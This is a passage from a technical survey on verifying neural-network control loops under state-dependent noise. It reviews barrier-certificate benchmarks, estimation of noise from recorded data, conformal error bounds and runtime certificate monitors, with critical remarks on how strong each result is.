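In this table, w and v are noise terms whose own distributions do not depend on the state. The last column gives the main addition needed for a neural feedback loop with state-dependent noise.

| Source | Noise in the model | What has to be added |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrete time** | | |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, 2022 | Additive, with a remark on F(x,v) | Linear bounds on products of state and noise, a term for the tail, and B = 1 outside the region |
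| Mazouz and colleagues, 2022 | Additive Gaussian with constant covariance | Bounded variables for the entries of G |
| Skovbekk and colleagues, 2023 | General f(x,w) | Bounds on the network's output over each cell |
| Mazouz and colleagues, 2024 | General f(x,v) | Kernel bounds, for example from noise partitioning |
| Mazouz and colleagues, 2025 | Additive Gaussian with constant covariance | Kernel bounds that allow for changes in size and direction |
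| *StochasticBarrier.jl*, 2026 | Additive Gaussian, uncorrelated, with fixed variances | New routines for the expectation or the kernel |
| Mazouz and colleagues, 2026 | Polynomial f(x,u,w) with a closed-form moment generating function | Relaxations of the neural network |
| **Continuous time** | | |
| Neustroev and colleagues, 2025 | G may depend on time, state and control | Mixed second derivatives if one source drives several states |
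| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Constant noise matrix | Bounds on GGᵀ and on the size of the second derivatives |
| *Training with Hard Constraints*, 2026 | G may depend on the state but not on the control | Mixed second derivatives, and bounds on the network inside G |

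## Computer experiments on systems with state-dependent noise

Several of the algorithms in the table above allow state-dependent noise in their equations, but few published experiments include it. Nearly all of the experiments that include it use a linear plant in which the noise in each coordinate is proportional to that coordinate.

### Bounded multiplicative noise on a grid

In 2023, Skovbekk and colleagues tested noise partitioning on a two-dimensional system with no neural network. The system multiplies the state by a matrix with rows (0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8), then multiplies each coordinate by its own random factor. The factors are Gaussian with mean 1, restricted to the range from 0.9 to 1.1. The program uses an interval Markov chain, rather than a barrier certificate, to find the cells from which the system reaches a goal and avoids obstacles with probability at least 0.9. This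 took two minutes, compared with about 90 seconds for a different linear system with additive noise. Because the dynamics differ as well as the noise, the comparison doesn't show how much multiplicative noise adds to the running time.

This is a mild test because the factors are bounded. The rows of A sum to 0.8 and 0.9, so even if both factors equal 1.1, the largest coordinate shrinks by at least 1% per step, and every trajectory tends to the origin regardless of the noise.

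*AMYTISS* (Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues, 2020) presents software that turns a noisy system into a finite Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and inputs, and computes a controller for it. The user can choose additive noise or noise that multiplies each coordinate. Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues used additive noise in all their case studies because the two tools they compared theirs with accept no other kind. Their tool predates the work of Skovbekk and colleagues, who knew of no earlier abstraction method that handled multiplicative noise explicitly.

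Multiplicative noise also disables the tool's main way of saving memory. With constant Gaussian noise, only a fixed number of cells around the expected next state have a non-negligible probability, so the program can reserve the same small amount of memory for every state and input. With multiplicative noise, that number varies with the state. The program can instead recompute probabilities as needed instead of storing them. For a seven-dimensional car model with additive noise, recomputing reduced memory use from 10,169 MB to 31 MB and raised the running time on a graphics processor from 826 to 1,252 seconds.

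### Geometric Brownian motion in two dimensions

The standard continuous-time test comes from Neustroev and colleagues. Their plant is

dx = (Ax + π(x)) dt + 0.2 diag(x) dW,

where A has rows (−0.5, 1) and (−1, −0.5), and diag(x) is the diagonal matrix with the state on its diagonal. The controller is the formula π(x) = −x, not a neural network. (The paper prints a minus sign before the control, which would make the loop unstable. *Training with Hard Constraints* prints the plus sign.) Starting near (50, −50), the system must reach the square where both coordinates are at most 25 in size, without entering the strip x₁ ≤ −80. The modelled domain extends to 100 in each direction.

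Their other benchmark is an inverted pendulum. In both cases the certificate is a neural network, and the required probability is 0.9 each for reaching the goal safely and for staying there.

| | Geometric Brownian motion | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.2 times each coordinate | Constant, in the angular velocity only |
| Controller | π(x) = −x | Neural network |
| Cells before splitting | 40,000 | 160,000 |
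| Maximum rounds of splitting | 2 | 5 |
| Average time per verification | 21.1 s | 14.9 s |
| Average number of verifications | 11.2 | 3.2 |

The averages cover five training runs. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 240 seconds of verification for geometric Brownian motion and 50 for the pendulum. This difference cannot be attributed to the state-dependent noise, because the plant, the controller and the grid also differ. The order reverses when the task changes. *Training with Hard Constraints* reports a rerun of the same method without the requirement to stay in the goal, in which the pendulum took 129 seconds and geometric Brownian motion took 54.

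### From two dimensions to five

*Training with Hard Constraints* puts the verifier's bounds into the training loss, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. The program splits cells where a condition fails and merges neighbouring cells where it holds by a wide margin. The target reach-avoid probability was 0.95 in each test below. Times and cell counts are averages over five runs.

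| Benchmark | Earlier method | Bounds in the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 129 s, 49,306 cells | 423 s, 9,227 cells |
| Geometric Brownian motion, 2 dimensions | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
| 3 dimensions | Out of memory at 434,186 cells | 640 s, 7,319 cells |
| 4 dimensions | Not attempted | 4,241 s, 61,228 cells |
| 5 dimensions | Not attempted | 114,282 s, 342,208 cells |

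The new method uses far fewer cells than the old one, but on the pendulum it took more than three times as long. The five-dimensional run took almost 32 hours.

These figures don't measure the effect of dimension alone, because the task changes too. In two dimensions, the unsafe strip fills 10% of the domain. In three, the state is unsafe only if x₁ and x₃ are both at or below −80, which is true in 1% of the domain. In five, four coordinates must all be that low, which is true in 0.01%. The outer boundary of the domain also counts as unsafe, but the strong pull towards the origin keeps most paths away from it.

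### How difficult is this benchmark?

The two-dimensional problem has a certificate that one can check by hand. Let

Q = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂².

Q is at most 3,025 on the initial set and at least 4,800 on the unsafe set, including the outer boundary. Its generator is at most −1.79Q. For a power of Q, the noise adds a second-order term, and

L(Q^q) ≤ qQ^q (−1.79 + 0.0933(q − 1)).

The right side is negative for q = 20. Since (4,800/3,025)²⁰ is about 10,200, the function (Q/3,025)²⁰ proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.9999. This exceeds the 0.95 required of the neural certificates, so success on this benchmark is weak evidence that the neural method would work on plants for which nobody can guess a certificate.

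The problem is easy partly because the noise is weak compared with the control. The noise could be 8.7 times as strong before the mean of ‖x‖² stopped shrinking. The problem is also easy because the noise is proportional to the distance from the origin, so a path becomes steadier as it approaches the goal. The noise is exactly zero at the origin, which matters for staying in the goal forever but much less for reaching it, because the origin lies inside the goal.

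No published study appears to certify the same loop under both additive and state-dependent noise. For this benchmark, the function Q allows a rough comparison of the two. The figures below are direct calculations, each using a function of Q chosen to suit the noise.

| Noise in each coordinate | Guaranteed reach-avoid probability |
|---|---|
| 0.2 times the coordinate, as in the benchmark | 0.9999 |
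| Constant 10, the benchmark's level at a distance of 50 | 0.99997 |
| Constant 20, the benchmark's level at the edge of the domain | 0.90 |

An engineer who measured the noise near the start and assumed it was constant would get the result in the second row, which is a proof about the wrong system. The last row uses the largest noise in the domain and misses the 0.95 target, though a function of another form might reach it. For this loop, modelling the state dependence improves the guarantee, and the noise does not prevent certification.

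### Ten dimensions, with conditions checked at random states

To go beyond five dimensions, *Training with Hard Constraints* gives up checking every state. The sampled version works in three steps.

1. Train the certificate network V in the ordinary way, then fix every layer except the last. Both V and its generator are now linear in the remaining weights.
2. Draw N random states and require the certificate conditions to hold at those states only.
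3. Choose the remaining weights with a linear program that makes the certified probability as large as possible.

A theorem about such programs limits how often the conditions can fail elsewhere. With confidence 1 − δ, a new random state violates them with probability at most ε, provided that

N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε,

where d is the number of weights that the program chooses. The dimension of the state does not appear. At N = 100,000, for example, ε is 0.0013 for the two-dimensional problem, where the last hidden layer has 64 neurons, and 0.00056 for the five-dimensional one, where it has 16. (These values are slightly smaller than the formula gives. They match the exact binomial bound that it simplifies.)

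In ten dimensions, a million samples took 94 seconds and gave ε = 0.00013 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The linear program returned a reach-avoid probability above 0.9999, but *Training with Hard Constraints* notes that this number is a guarantee only if the conditions also hold at all unsampled states.

The certified probability can be meaningless even if the conditions fail only on a very small set. Suppose a one-dimensional state follows dx = dt + 0.1 dW from x = 0, with its goal at x ≤ −1 and unsafe states at x ≥ 1. The drift almost always carries it to the unsafe side. Let V equal 1 − x/2 up to x = 0.999 and then rise smoothly to 20 at x = 1. Its generator is −0.5 everywhere except in the last thousandth of a unit, which is 0.05% of the interval between the goal and the unsafe states. Outside that sliver, V meets all the conditions for a probability of 0.95, but the true probability is practically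 zero. The violation matters because every path to the unsafe set crosses the sliver. A network with moderate weights could not rise so steeply, but the sampling theorem does not use this fact.

In ten dimensions, a set with a small volume can still be wide. The sampling gives the initial, goal and unsafe sets a probability of 0.1 each and spreads the remaining 0.7 over the rest of the domain. A violating set with probability 0.00013 could therefore be a cube with sides of about 85 in a domain 200 wide, while the goal set is a cube with sides of only 50.

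A certificate must also be high on the outer boundary of the domain, because nothing is known about a path after it leaves. But the boundary has no volume, so uniform sampling almost surely picks no points on it. In the geometric Brownian motion problems, V could be too low on most of the boundary without violating the theorem. Sampling the boundary separately would help, as would adding a layer of unsafe states just inside it, as in the Lorenz benchmark.

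The sampled method is still useful for finding certificates. In every benchmark, at least one sampled state violated a condition before the program adjusted the last layer, so ordinary training alone was not enough. An engineer could use the result as a candidate and then verify it over cells, at least in low dimensions.

Another experiment shows that small errors at sampled points can be misleading. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) trains networks to approximate the best achievable reach-avoid probability, which satisfies a differential equation. On a one-dimensional problem with constant noise and a known answer, a method that relies on the equation learned a nearly trivial function in six of ten runs, even though its errors in the equation were no larger than in the successful runs. Adding data from simulated trajectories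 prevented these failures. On a seven-state model of a drifting car, the best network had a mean squared error of 0.0586, or a typical error of 0.24 in a probability. Such a network may help in choosing a controller, but it does not provide a certificate.

### Controllers trained together with their certificates

The cell-based method in *Training with Hard Constraints* can also train the controller. The loss then depends on both networks, so training also adjusts the controller to meet the certificate conditions. All four controllers below reached the target of 0.95, and every simulated run succeeded.

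| Plant | Noise | Controller | Time | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Constant | 8 hidden neurons | 291 s | 3,944 |
| Geometric Brownian motion, goal away from the origin | 0.2 times each coordinate | 16 hidden neurons | 342 s | 1,681 |
| Lorenz system, 3 dimensions | Constant | Linear, no hidden layer | 14,176 s | 68,502 |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor, 3 dimensions | Constant | 64 hidden neurons | 82,071 s | 167,411 |

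Only the second row combines a neural controller with state-dependent noise, so it is the most relevant test for this subject. It is also a better test than the version with a fixed controller. The goal is now the rectangle with x₁ between 20 and 40 and x₂ between −25 and 25. Without control, paths spiral past it towards the origin. The origin lies outside the goal, so V must decrease there too. The noise and the plant's own drift both vanish at the origin, so only the network's output can make V decrease. The network therefore has to push the state away from the only point without noise and then bring it to a region where the noise in x₁ is between 4 and 8.

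The XV-15 is the most realistic of the four plants. It is a NASA aircraft whose rotors tilt from vertical for hovering to horizontal for forward flight. The model's three states are airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt, and the network sets the thrust, the angle of attack and the tilting rate. The aircraft must accelerate from an airspeed of about 30 to between 65 and 85 (presumably in m/s) while the rotors tilt from about 60 degrees to about 30. Training took almost 23 hours.

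The aerodynamics are nonlinear, but the noise is not state-dependent. The appendix gives it as the constant column

(0.5, 0.1π/180, 0.1π/180),

so the angles receive noise of 0.1 degrees per square root of a unit of time. The same column applies at every airspeed and tilt. If gusts were the main cause, the noise in the airspeed should grow with the airspeed, as in the running example. Between 30 and 75 m/s, its standard deviation would increase by a factor of 2.5 and its variance by more than six. The flight-path angle is different, because its equation divides the aerodynamic force by the speed. That cancels the growth, so constant noise may be a fair model for this angle at a fixed rotor tilt.

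The model in the paper would permit such a change, but nobody appears to have published results with it. The XV-15 certificate shows that the method can handle complicated drift in three dimensions, and the second row of the table shows the same for simple state-dependent noise in two, but no experiment combines the two difficulties.

### Control-dependent noise is missing from the tests

No published experiment appears to certify a neural feedback loop in which the control input changes the size or direction of the noise, although the theory often allows such noise. Neustroev and colleagues give only one example, the unstable plant that injected noise stabilises. They simulate a single path for each of three noise levels and do not train a certificate.

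Hoshino and Nakahira also let the noise depend on the control in their equations, but use additive noise in both experiments. Their theory assumes noise in every direction at every state and for every input, which excludes a thruster whose error vanishes when it is off. Mazouz and colleagues test their time-varying certificates only on benchmarks with additive Gaussian noise of constant covariance. One benchmark is a three-dimensional linearised aircraft model with a conventional linear controller. A time-varying certificate of degree 6 guarantees this system a reach-avoid probability of 0.98 and took 69 seconds to compute, while a time-invariant certificate needed degree 24 to give any useful guarantee. This test would be straightforward to repeat with an actuator error proportional to the command, since the next state would still be a polynomial.

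The nearest published case is *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Xia and Cosner, 2026), which covers systems that follow a stochastic differential equation until they touch something, then jump to a random new state. The control acts only at contact, where it determines the distribution of the state after the jump. Xia and Cosner use dribbling a ball as their example. They search for the certificate with a linear program and verify it in a separate step.

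In one comparison, the certified region covers 93.6% of the true one. In the dribbling problem, a filter based on the certificate reduces collisions from 68 to zero over 200 episodes. That result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to about 1.5%. The filter can constrain any controller, including a neural network. But the control does not affect the noise between contacts, so the method does not cover a thruster or motor whose error changes continuously with the command.

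## Recorded data: how noise varies in real machines, and certificates estimated from samples

The computer experiments took the noise law as given. On a real machine, an engineer has to infer it from recorded runs, usually from the residual

r = x⁺ − f(x,u),

which is the difference between the next state that the sensors recorded and the one that the model predicted.

### What a residual contains

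Ground robots already use command-dependent noise in everyday software. The lecture notes *Motion Planning* give the velocity motion model, in which a robot commanded to drive at speed v and turn at rate ω has a Gaussian speed error with variance

α₁v² + α₂ω².

With α₁ = 0.01 and no turning, the standard deviation of the speed error is 10% of the speed, so it is zero when the robot stands still. A similar formula covers the error in the turn rate, and slides from CEI Lab add a random error in the final heading. *Struct Motion_Noise*, a documentation page from the widely used robot software project ROS, credits its version of the model to the textbook *Probabilistic Robotics* by Thrun and others.

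These formulas are models with tunable parameters, not measurements. Nav2, an open-source navigation package, applies a similar rule to recorded movements, which it splits into a turn, a straight drive and a second turn. A robot reversing in a straight line would appear to make a half turn first, so the formula would assign it a large error. To avoid this, Nav2 measures each turn from straight ahead or straight back, whichever is closer.

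The parameters also depend on the length of the time step. Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s for 10 seconds with α₁ = 0.01 and a fresh error at each step. The position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m with steps of 0.1 seconds, but 0.03 m with steps of 0.01 seconds. An engineer who fits α₁ to data at one time step and certifies the loop at another has to convert α₁ to the new time step.

Flight studies of aircraft mostly fit the residual's average, and measurements of its variance at each airspeed or thrust are hard to find. *Temporal Cascading of Planning and Control for Quadrotor MPC* (Reiter, Qin et al., 2025) describes the residual force on a four-rotor drone as a polynomial in the drone's velocity and mean squared motor speed, with 16 coefficients fitted to real data. The polynomial always gives the same force for the same velocity and motor speed, so the part of the residual it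 describes is model error, not randomness.

Model error can look like state-dependent noise. If a drone's plant model leaves out drag and the drone flies equally often in both directions, the residuals average zero and their spread grows with speed. A certificate that treats these residuals as independent noise at each step assumes that they partly cancel over time, but drag always opposes the motion.

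Thrust errors also have a systematic part. *HDVIO2.0* (2025) trains networks on flights without external forces, so the residuals they learn come from aerodynamic effects and mismatches between commanded or measured thrust and the actual force. An engineer should move whatever such a network can predict into f and treat only the remainder as noise.

Some of the remainder depends on quantities that the model does not track. *NeuroBEM* (2021) treats the airflow around a quadrotor as a hidden state and estimates it from the last 50 milliseconds of velocities and motor speeds. The best of three convolutional networks predicted the force on unseen data with a root-mean-square error of 0.352 N. *AERMANI-Diffusion* (2025) reports that the residual forces in real flights of a drone with a robot arm form overlapping clusters. The same state and command can produce different forces depending on the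 payload, the arm's posture or the recent motion.

The barrier proof requires noise that is independent of the past, given the current state. Suppose an unknown payload shifts a drone's acceleration by +0.5 or −0.5 m/s² for a whole flight. If an engineer models the shift as fresh noise in steps of 0.01 seconds, the speed error after one second has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s. The real error is ten times as large, at 0.5 m/s. The engineer can fix this by adding the payload to the state or by certifying the loop for each payload separately. Repeating a manoeuvre from the same state within one flight helps separate the constant shift from random noise, because only the noise should change between repeats.

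### Pooling the residuals

Once the engineer has removed the predictable part, the simplest step is to pool the residuals from all states and treat them as samples of one distribution. This is correct for additive noise. But suppose half the data come from slow states, where the standard deviation is 0.1, and half from fast states, where it is 0.5. The pooled variance is the average of 0.01 and 0.25, so the pooled standard deviation is about 0.36. The table shows the probability of a disturbance larger than 1 in size.

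| Noise model | Slow states | Fast states |
|---|---|---|
| True Gaussian noise | Practically 0 | 4.6% |
| Pooled samples | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Gaussian with the pooled deviation | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The result is worse if the dangerous states are rare in the data, as they usually are when a cautious pilot collects it. With 1% of the samples from fast states, the pooled deviation is 0.11, and the model understates the variance in those states by a factor of 20. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

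*A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2024) assumes additive noise with an unknown distribution and a known f. It uses a linear program built from noise samples to search for a piecewise linear barrier function. The paper states that independent measurements of the full state can be used in place of noise samples because the noise is additive. Since f is known, each measured transition gives one draw from the noise distribution.

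Suppose the noise depends on the state and the recorded states are independent random draws. The pooled residuals are then independent draws from a mixture of the noise distributions across states. The theorem would still hold, but for a system that draws its noise from this mixture in every state. In the example, that system is safer than the real one at high speed. One of the paper's benchmarks is a vehicle in wind, where the effect of a gust would normally grow with airspeed.

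Their method needs relatively little data for high confidence. The number of samples it needs grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the accepted probability that the data are misleading. They contrast this with an earlier method whose requirement grows in proportion to 1/δ. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion multiplies the earlier method's requirement by ten million. Under the sampling bound from the ten-dimensional experiment, with a tolerated violation probability of 1%, the same reduction adds about 3,200 samples.

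Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, tested a controller with pooled residuals on a real four-legged robot. The three-by-one-metre course had a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. Their model allows the disturbance to enter the dynamics in any way, but assumes its distribution does not depend on the state. They collected disturbances from 5,000 steps on the course and required a safety condition to hold on average over the samples, with a margin for sampling error.

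The robot stayed safe in four of five runs, while the unfiltered controller and a filter that ignored the disturbance repeatedly left the safe set. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 28% to 99%. The data came from the course used for the test, so the pooled distribution probably matched the test conditions well. A different speed or slope could change that distribution.

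### Dividing by a known noise matrix

If the engineer knows how the noise scales, pooling becomes valid again. With x⁺ = f(x,u) + G(x,u)w and an invertible G, each residual gives one sample

w = G(x,u)⁻¹ r,

and these samples have the same distribution in every state. Measurements at low speed then help to describe the noise at high speed.

The certificates in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) can use such samples. The system is x⁺ = f(x,d), where f is known and continuous and d may enter in any way. This includes noise of the form G(x)w, with d = w, but only if G is known, because otherwise the engineer can't recover the samples of d. The disturbance must also stay within a bounded set, so the engineer has to truncate Gaussian noise first, as before.

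Wu and colleagues also question the use of Chebyshev's inequality in several earlier data-driven papers, which apply it to a certificate chosen with the same data. The inequality bounds the sampling error for one function fixed in advance. Suppose a search compares 1,000 candidates, and each has a 1% chance of looking much better on the data than it is. If these errors are independent, the probability that at least one candidate is misleading is above 99.99%, and the search tends to select such a candidate. Wu and colleagues use bounds that hold for a whole family of functions at once, which require more samples for more flexible families.

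The gust in the running example does not have the form G(x)w with one fixed scalar distribution, but the engineer can recover it from recorded data in the same way. If V is the airspeed in calm air and the sensors record the squared airspeed, subtracting V from the square root of the recorded value gives the gust w, provided that V + w is positive. In general, the engineer needs to solve x⁺ = F(x,u,w) for w.

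Control-dependent noise is a favourable case, because the engineer knows the network's output exactly. For an actuator with a proportional error of 5%, dividing each residual by 0.05π(x) gives a sample of w. But the division magnifies measurement error when the command is small. A sensor error of 0.01 produces an error in w of 0.1 at a command of 2, and of 1 at a command of 0.2, which equals the standard deviation of w. The engineer may therefore have to leave out samples from small commands.

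An engineer can test the assumed G by grouping the samples of w by speed or command and comparing the spread in each group. From 200 Gaussian samples, the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 5%, so an error of 15% in G should be visible. If a thruster has a fixed error as well as a proportional one, the spread would be larger than expected at small commands. The test has little power for states that the machine has rarely visited, so the certificate depends on the formula for G there.

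### Estimating the expected value at each state

If no formula for G is available, the way the noise changes with the state has to be inferred from data. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) writes the next state as a general function f(x,w) and replaces the expected next value of B with an average over samples. This requires many next states sampled from the same starting state, which is possible in a simulator but not on an aircraft in flight.

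The number of repeats can be large. An error of 0.001 per step in the expected increase of B adds up to 0.05 over 50 steps. If B(x⁺) has variance 0.01, Chebyshev's inequality requires a million samples at one state to achieve an accuracy of 0.001 with 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, for B between 0 and 1, requires about 2.6 million. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻⁹ increases these numbers to 10 trillion for Chebyshev's and only about 11 million for Hoeffding's.

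Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, avoid repeats by borrowing information from nearby states. Their tool is the conditional mean embedding, which estimates an expected value directly without first fitting a noise distribution. A kernel function measures how similar two states are. For a state x, the method gives each recorded transition i a weight wᵢ(x) and estimates

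E[B(x⁺) | x] ≈ Σ wᵢ(x) B(xᵢ⁺).

The noise can therefore change in size, direction or shape with the state. To turn the estimate into a guarantee, Schön and colleagues add a margin proportional to a radius ε. If the true embedding lies within ε of the estimated one with a given confidence, the usual safety bound holds with that confidence.

The method's main weakness is the difficulty of finding the radius ε. Schön and colleagues report that the theoretical formulas are too conservative in practice, so users often choose ε by hand or calibrate it from data. The basic theory also assumes that states and inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from their ranges, which is not true of recorded runs. Schön and colleagues suggest that weaker conditions can suffice if one uses a smaller effective sample size.

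They test the method on two problems with 1,000 samples each. In the first, a nonlinear system in two dimensions, the certificate guarantees a safety probability of 0.50 over five steps, while simulations from one starting state give between 0.85 and 0.88. In the second, a neural network with two layers of 200 neurons steers a car past another vehicle. With ε = 0, the certificate covers only the estimated system and guarantees 0.537 over five steps. With ε = 0.021, it guarantees 0.0507. Both problems have additive Gaussian noise with constant variance, so they don't test how well the method learns a changing noise law.

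The estimate is least reliable where data are scarce, and it can make the system look safer than it is. The weights fall towards zero away from the recorded states, so the estimated expected value of B also falls towards zero, the most favourable value possible. With the squared exponential kernel that Schön and colleagues use, a single sample two length scales away has a weight of about e⁻², or 0.14. If B is 1 at the recorded next state, the estimate is about 0.14. The margin must cover this error, but the margin does not grow with distance from the data.

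The car example shows how much error the margin may have to cover. At ε = 0.021, the margin is 0.897. The reported guarantee implies that B starts no higher than 0.95 and that β is at most 0.19. If the estimates were accurate, B would therefore fall by at least 0.7 per step on average. Two such steps would make B negative, which is impossible, so while the car stays in the modelled region, some estimates must be too low.

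The basic computation grows with the cube of the number of samples, so filling the gaps with ten times the data would take about a thousand times the work.

### A learned noise model on a real drone

In the hardware test closest to the subject of this report, *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023) train a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns to produce random residuals typical of a given state. From its samples they compute a mean and a covariance at the drone's current state. The controller applies the same safety margin as the legged-robot controller in the discrete-time proofs, but with this state-dependent covariance instead of a constant one.

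In a simple simulation with known noise, the model learned from three minutes of data at 100 samples per second. The average error in the covariance was 0.095, while the true variances ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

A second simulation makes the noise grow near the ground. At height z in metres, its variance is proportional to

1 + 50e^(−30z²),

so it is 51 times as large at ground level as high above it, and most of the increase occurs in the last 40 centimetres. If a drone spent equal time at every height up to one metre, a pooled model would overstate the variance at the top by a factor of nine and understate it at the ground by a factor of more than five.

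Cosner and colleagues trained the model on 20 simulated flights and tested each controller 100 times. The controller using the learned model performed much like one using the true noise law. It was less conservative than the one using the pooled model, and more robust than controllers that left out the residuals or predicted only their mean. The proven bound is much weaker than these results, since the safety probability it guarantees over each two-second run is never above 0.19, even from the best starting state.

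The models for the real drone were trained on about two minutes of flight by a human pilot. In the first test, the drone fell from about two metres and had to avoid hitting the ground, with at least 50 trials per controller. The standard controller failed, but the controllers using the learned noise model, the pooled model and the mean-only network all kept the drone safe. Cosner and colleagues explain that the residuals had little randomness in this test, so correcting their mean was enough.

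In the second test, the drone carried a 0.55 kg load on a cable. It violated safety with the mean-only network but not with the noise model. The plot of this test averages 14 trajectories. If all 14 used the noise model, zero violations would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 19%. Cosner and colleagues did not fly the pooled model with the load, so the test shows that modelling randomness helps, but not whether letting the covariance vary with the state helps.

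The swinging load's position and speed are hidden from the controller and persist from one step to the next, so the load is also not random in the sense the proof requires. Adding its position and speed to the state would remove much of the apparent noise.

The proof also assumes that the mean and covariance are known exactly, so it does not allow for errors in the learned ones. It lets the residual depend on the state but not on the control input. If thrust error grows with thrust, a human pilot and the new controller produce different residuals at the same state. For a neural feedback loop, the model would have to take the command as an input, and the training flights would have to include the commands that the network gives.

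### Error sets that vary with the state

Bounding the prediction error is easier than learning its whole distribution. Conformal prediction bounds the next error by a high quantile of the sizes of past errors. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the next error exceeds the bound with at most a chosen probability p, whatever that distribution is. The bound can be used in the earlier method of checking safety against a bounded disturbance that varies with the state.

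The basic guarantee holds on average over states. In the pooled example, where half the data come from fast states, a bound that covers 95% of all errors covers practically all of them at slow states but only 90% at fast ones. If 1% of the data came from fast states, a 95% bound would cover just 31% of the errors there.

Computing a separate quantile in each region of the state space corrects this, but each region then needs enough data of its own. A 50-step certificate that loses at most 1% probability to exceptional disturbances needs p = 0.0002 per step. Conformal prediction needs at least 4,999 errors to give a finite bound at that level, so 100 regions need about half a million errors, spread evenly among them. For rarely visited regions the method gives an infinite bound, which is at least valid.

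*Neural Barriers* (2026) физically tests a controller that learns a residual model online and bounds the model's remaining error with a quantile that changes during operation. The quantile comes from weighted conformal prediction, which gives some past errors more influence than others. In 150-second runs, a comparison controller that adapted to uncertain dynamics without an accurate residual model violated the safety limits when the dynamics changed sharply. A quantile that follows recent errors can respond to such changes, but only after the errors have appeared.

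### Noise in the sensors

Cameras that estimate position with a neural network often make larger errors in some places than in others. Walia, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, model such a sensor as

z = (1 + p)ℓ(x) + v,

where ℓ(x) is the ideal measurement and p and v are Gaussian. The random factor p makes the error grow with the measured quantity. They compare an ordinary extended Kalman filter, which estimates the state under a fixed noise level, with a version that accounts for p. A safety filter then uses the estimated mean and covariance of the state. All the tests are simulations, with 100 runs for each and a measurement only every 10 seconds.

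| | Filter with multiplicative noise | Filter with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot on a line, limit at 5** | | |
| Largest true position | 4.958 | 4.636 |
| Tracking error | 0.013 | 0.248 |
| **Vehicle on a winding path** | | |
| Tracking error | 0.341 | 3.573 |
| Failed runs | 0% | 13.8% |

Most of the difference in the first test comes from a constant bias in the factor p rather than from random noise. p has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.001, so at a position of 5 the sensor reads about 0.5 too high, while the random part of p contributes 0.005. The ordinary filter assumes a mean of zero and does not correct for this bias. Correcting the sensor by a fixed 10% would probably remove most of the filter's disadvantage.

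The ordinary filter also looked safer than it is because the sensor read the position too high, which made the filter stop the robot early. If the sensor had read 10% too low, the same filter would have let the robot go to about 5.5, beyond the limit. In the second test, p has a standard deviation of 0.01, which is still small compared with its mean.

The ordinary filter also underestimated its own error, so a safety margin calculated from its variance is too small. On the winding path, its total variance averaged 0.128, compared with 0.301 for the other filter, although the ordinary filter's tracking error was ten times as large.

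A barrier certificate for the whole loop would have to include the filter, because the network acts on the filter's estimate. For a vehicle with four states, the estimated mean and covariance together contain 14 numbers, far more than the five dimensions that the cell-based verifiers have reached.

### Checking the certificate in operation

Any of these noise models can be wrong in states the data hardly cover, so it makes sense to keep testing the certificate while the machine runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* gives a monitor that does this without a noise model. Along the path the system takes, the monitor tests the condition that B does not rise on average. The noise may enter in any way, including through the control input.

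The monitor keeps a score M that starts at 1. After each step it multiplies M by

1 + λ(B(x⁺) − B(x)),

where it chooses λ ≥ 0 before seeing the new state, and small enough that the factor can't be negative. If the certificate is valid, M is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so an alarm at M = 100 is false in at most 1% of runs. In a test with a robot policy that takes images and language as input, evaluating B and updating the monitors took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average.

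State-dependent noise can make such a test slow. Suppose an engineer certifies the loop 0.9x + 0.1xw with B = x², but the real noise term is 0.5xw. The expected value of B then rises by 6% at each step, but random changes in B are much larger. Even if λ is set to the best constant fraction of its largest permitted value, the score takes more than 2,000 steps to reach 100 at its average growth rate. If the noise is too strong only near the edge of the safe set, the monitor gathers no evidence until the system gets there, and by then a single step may cause a failure.
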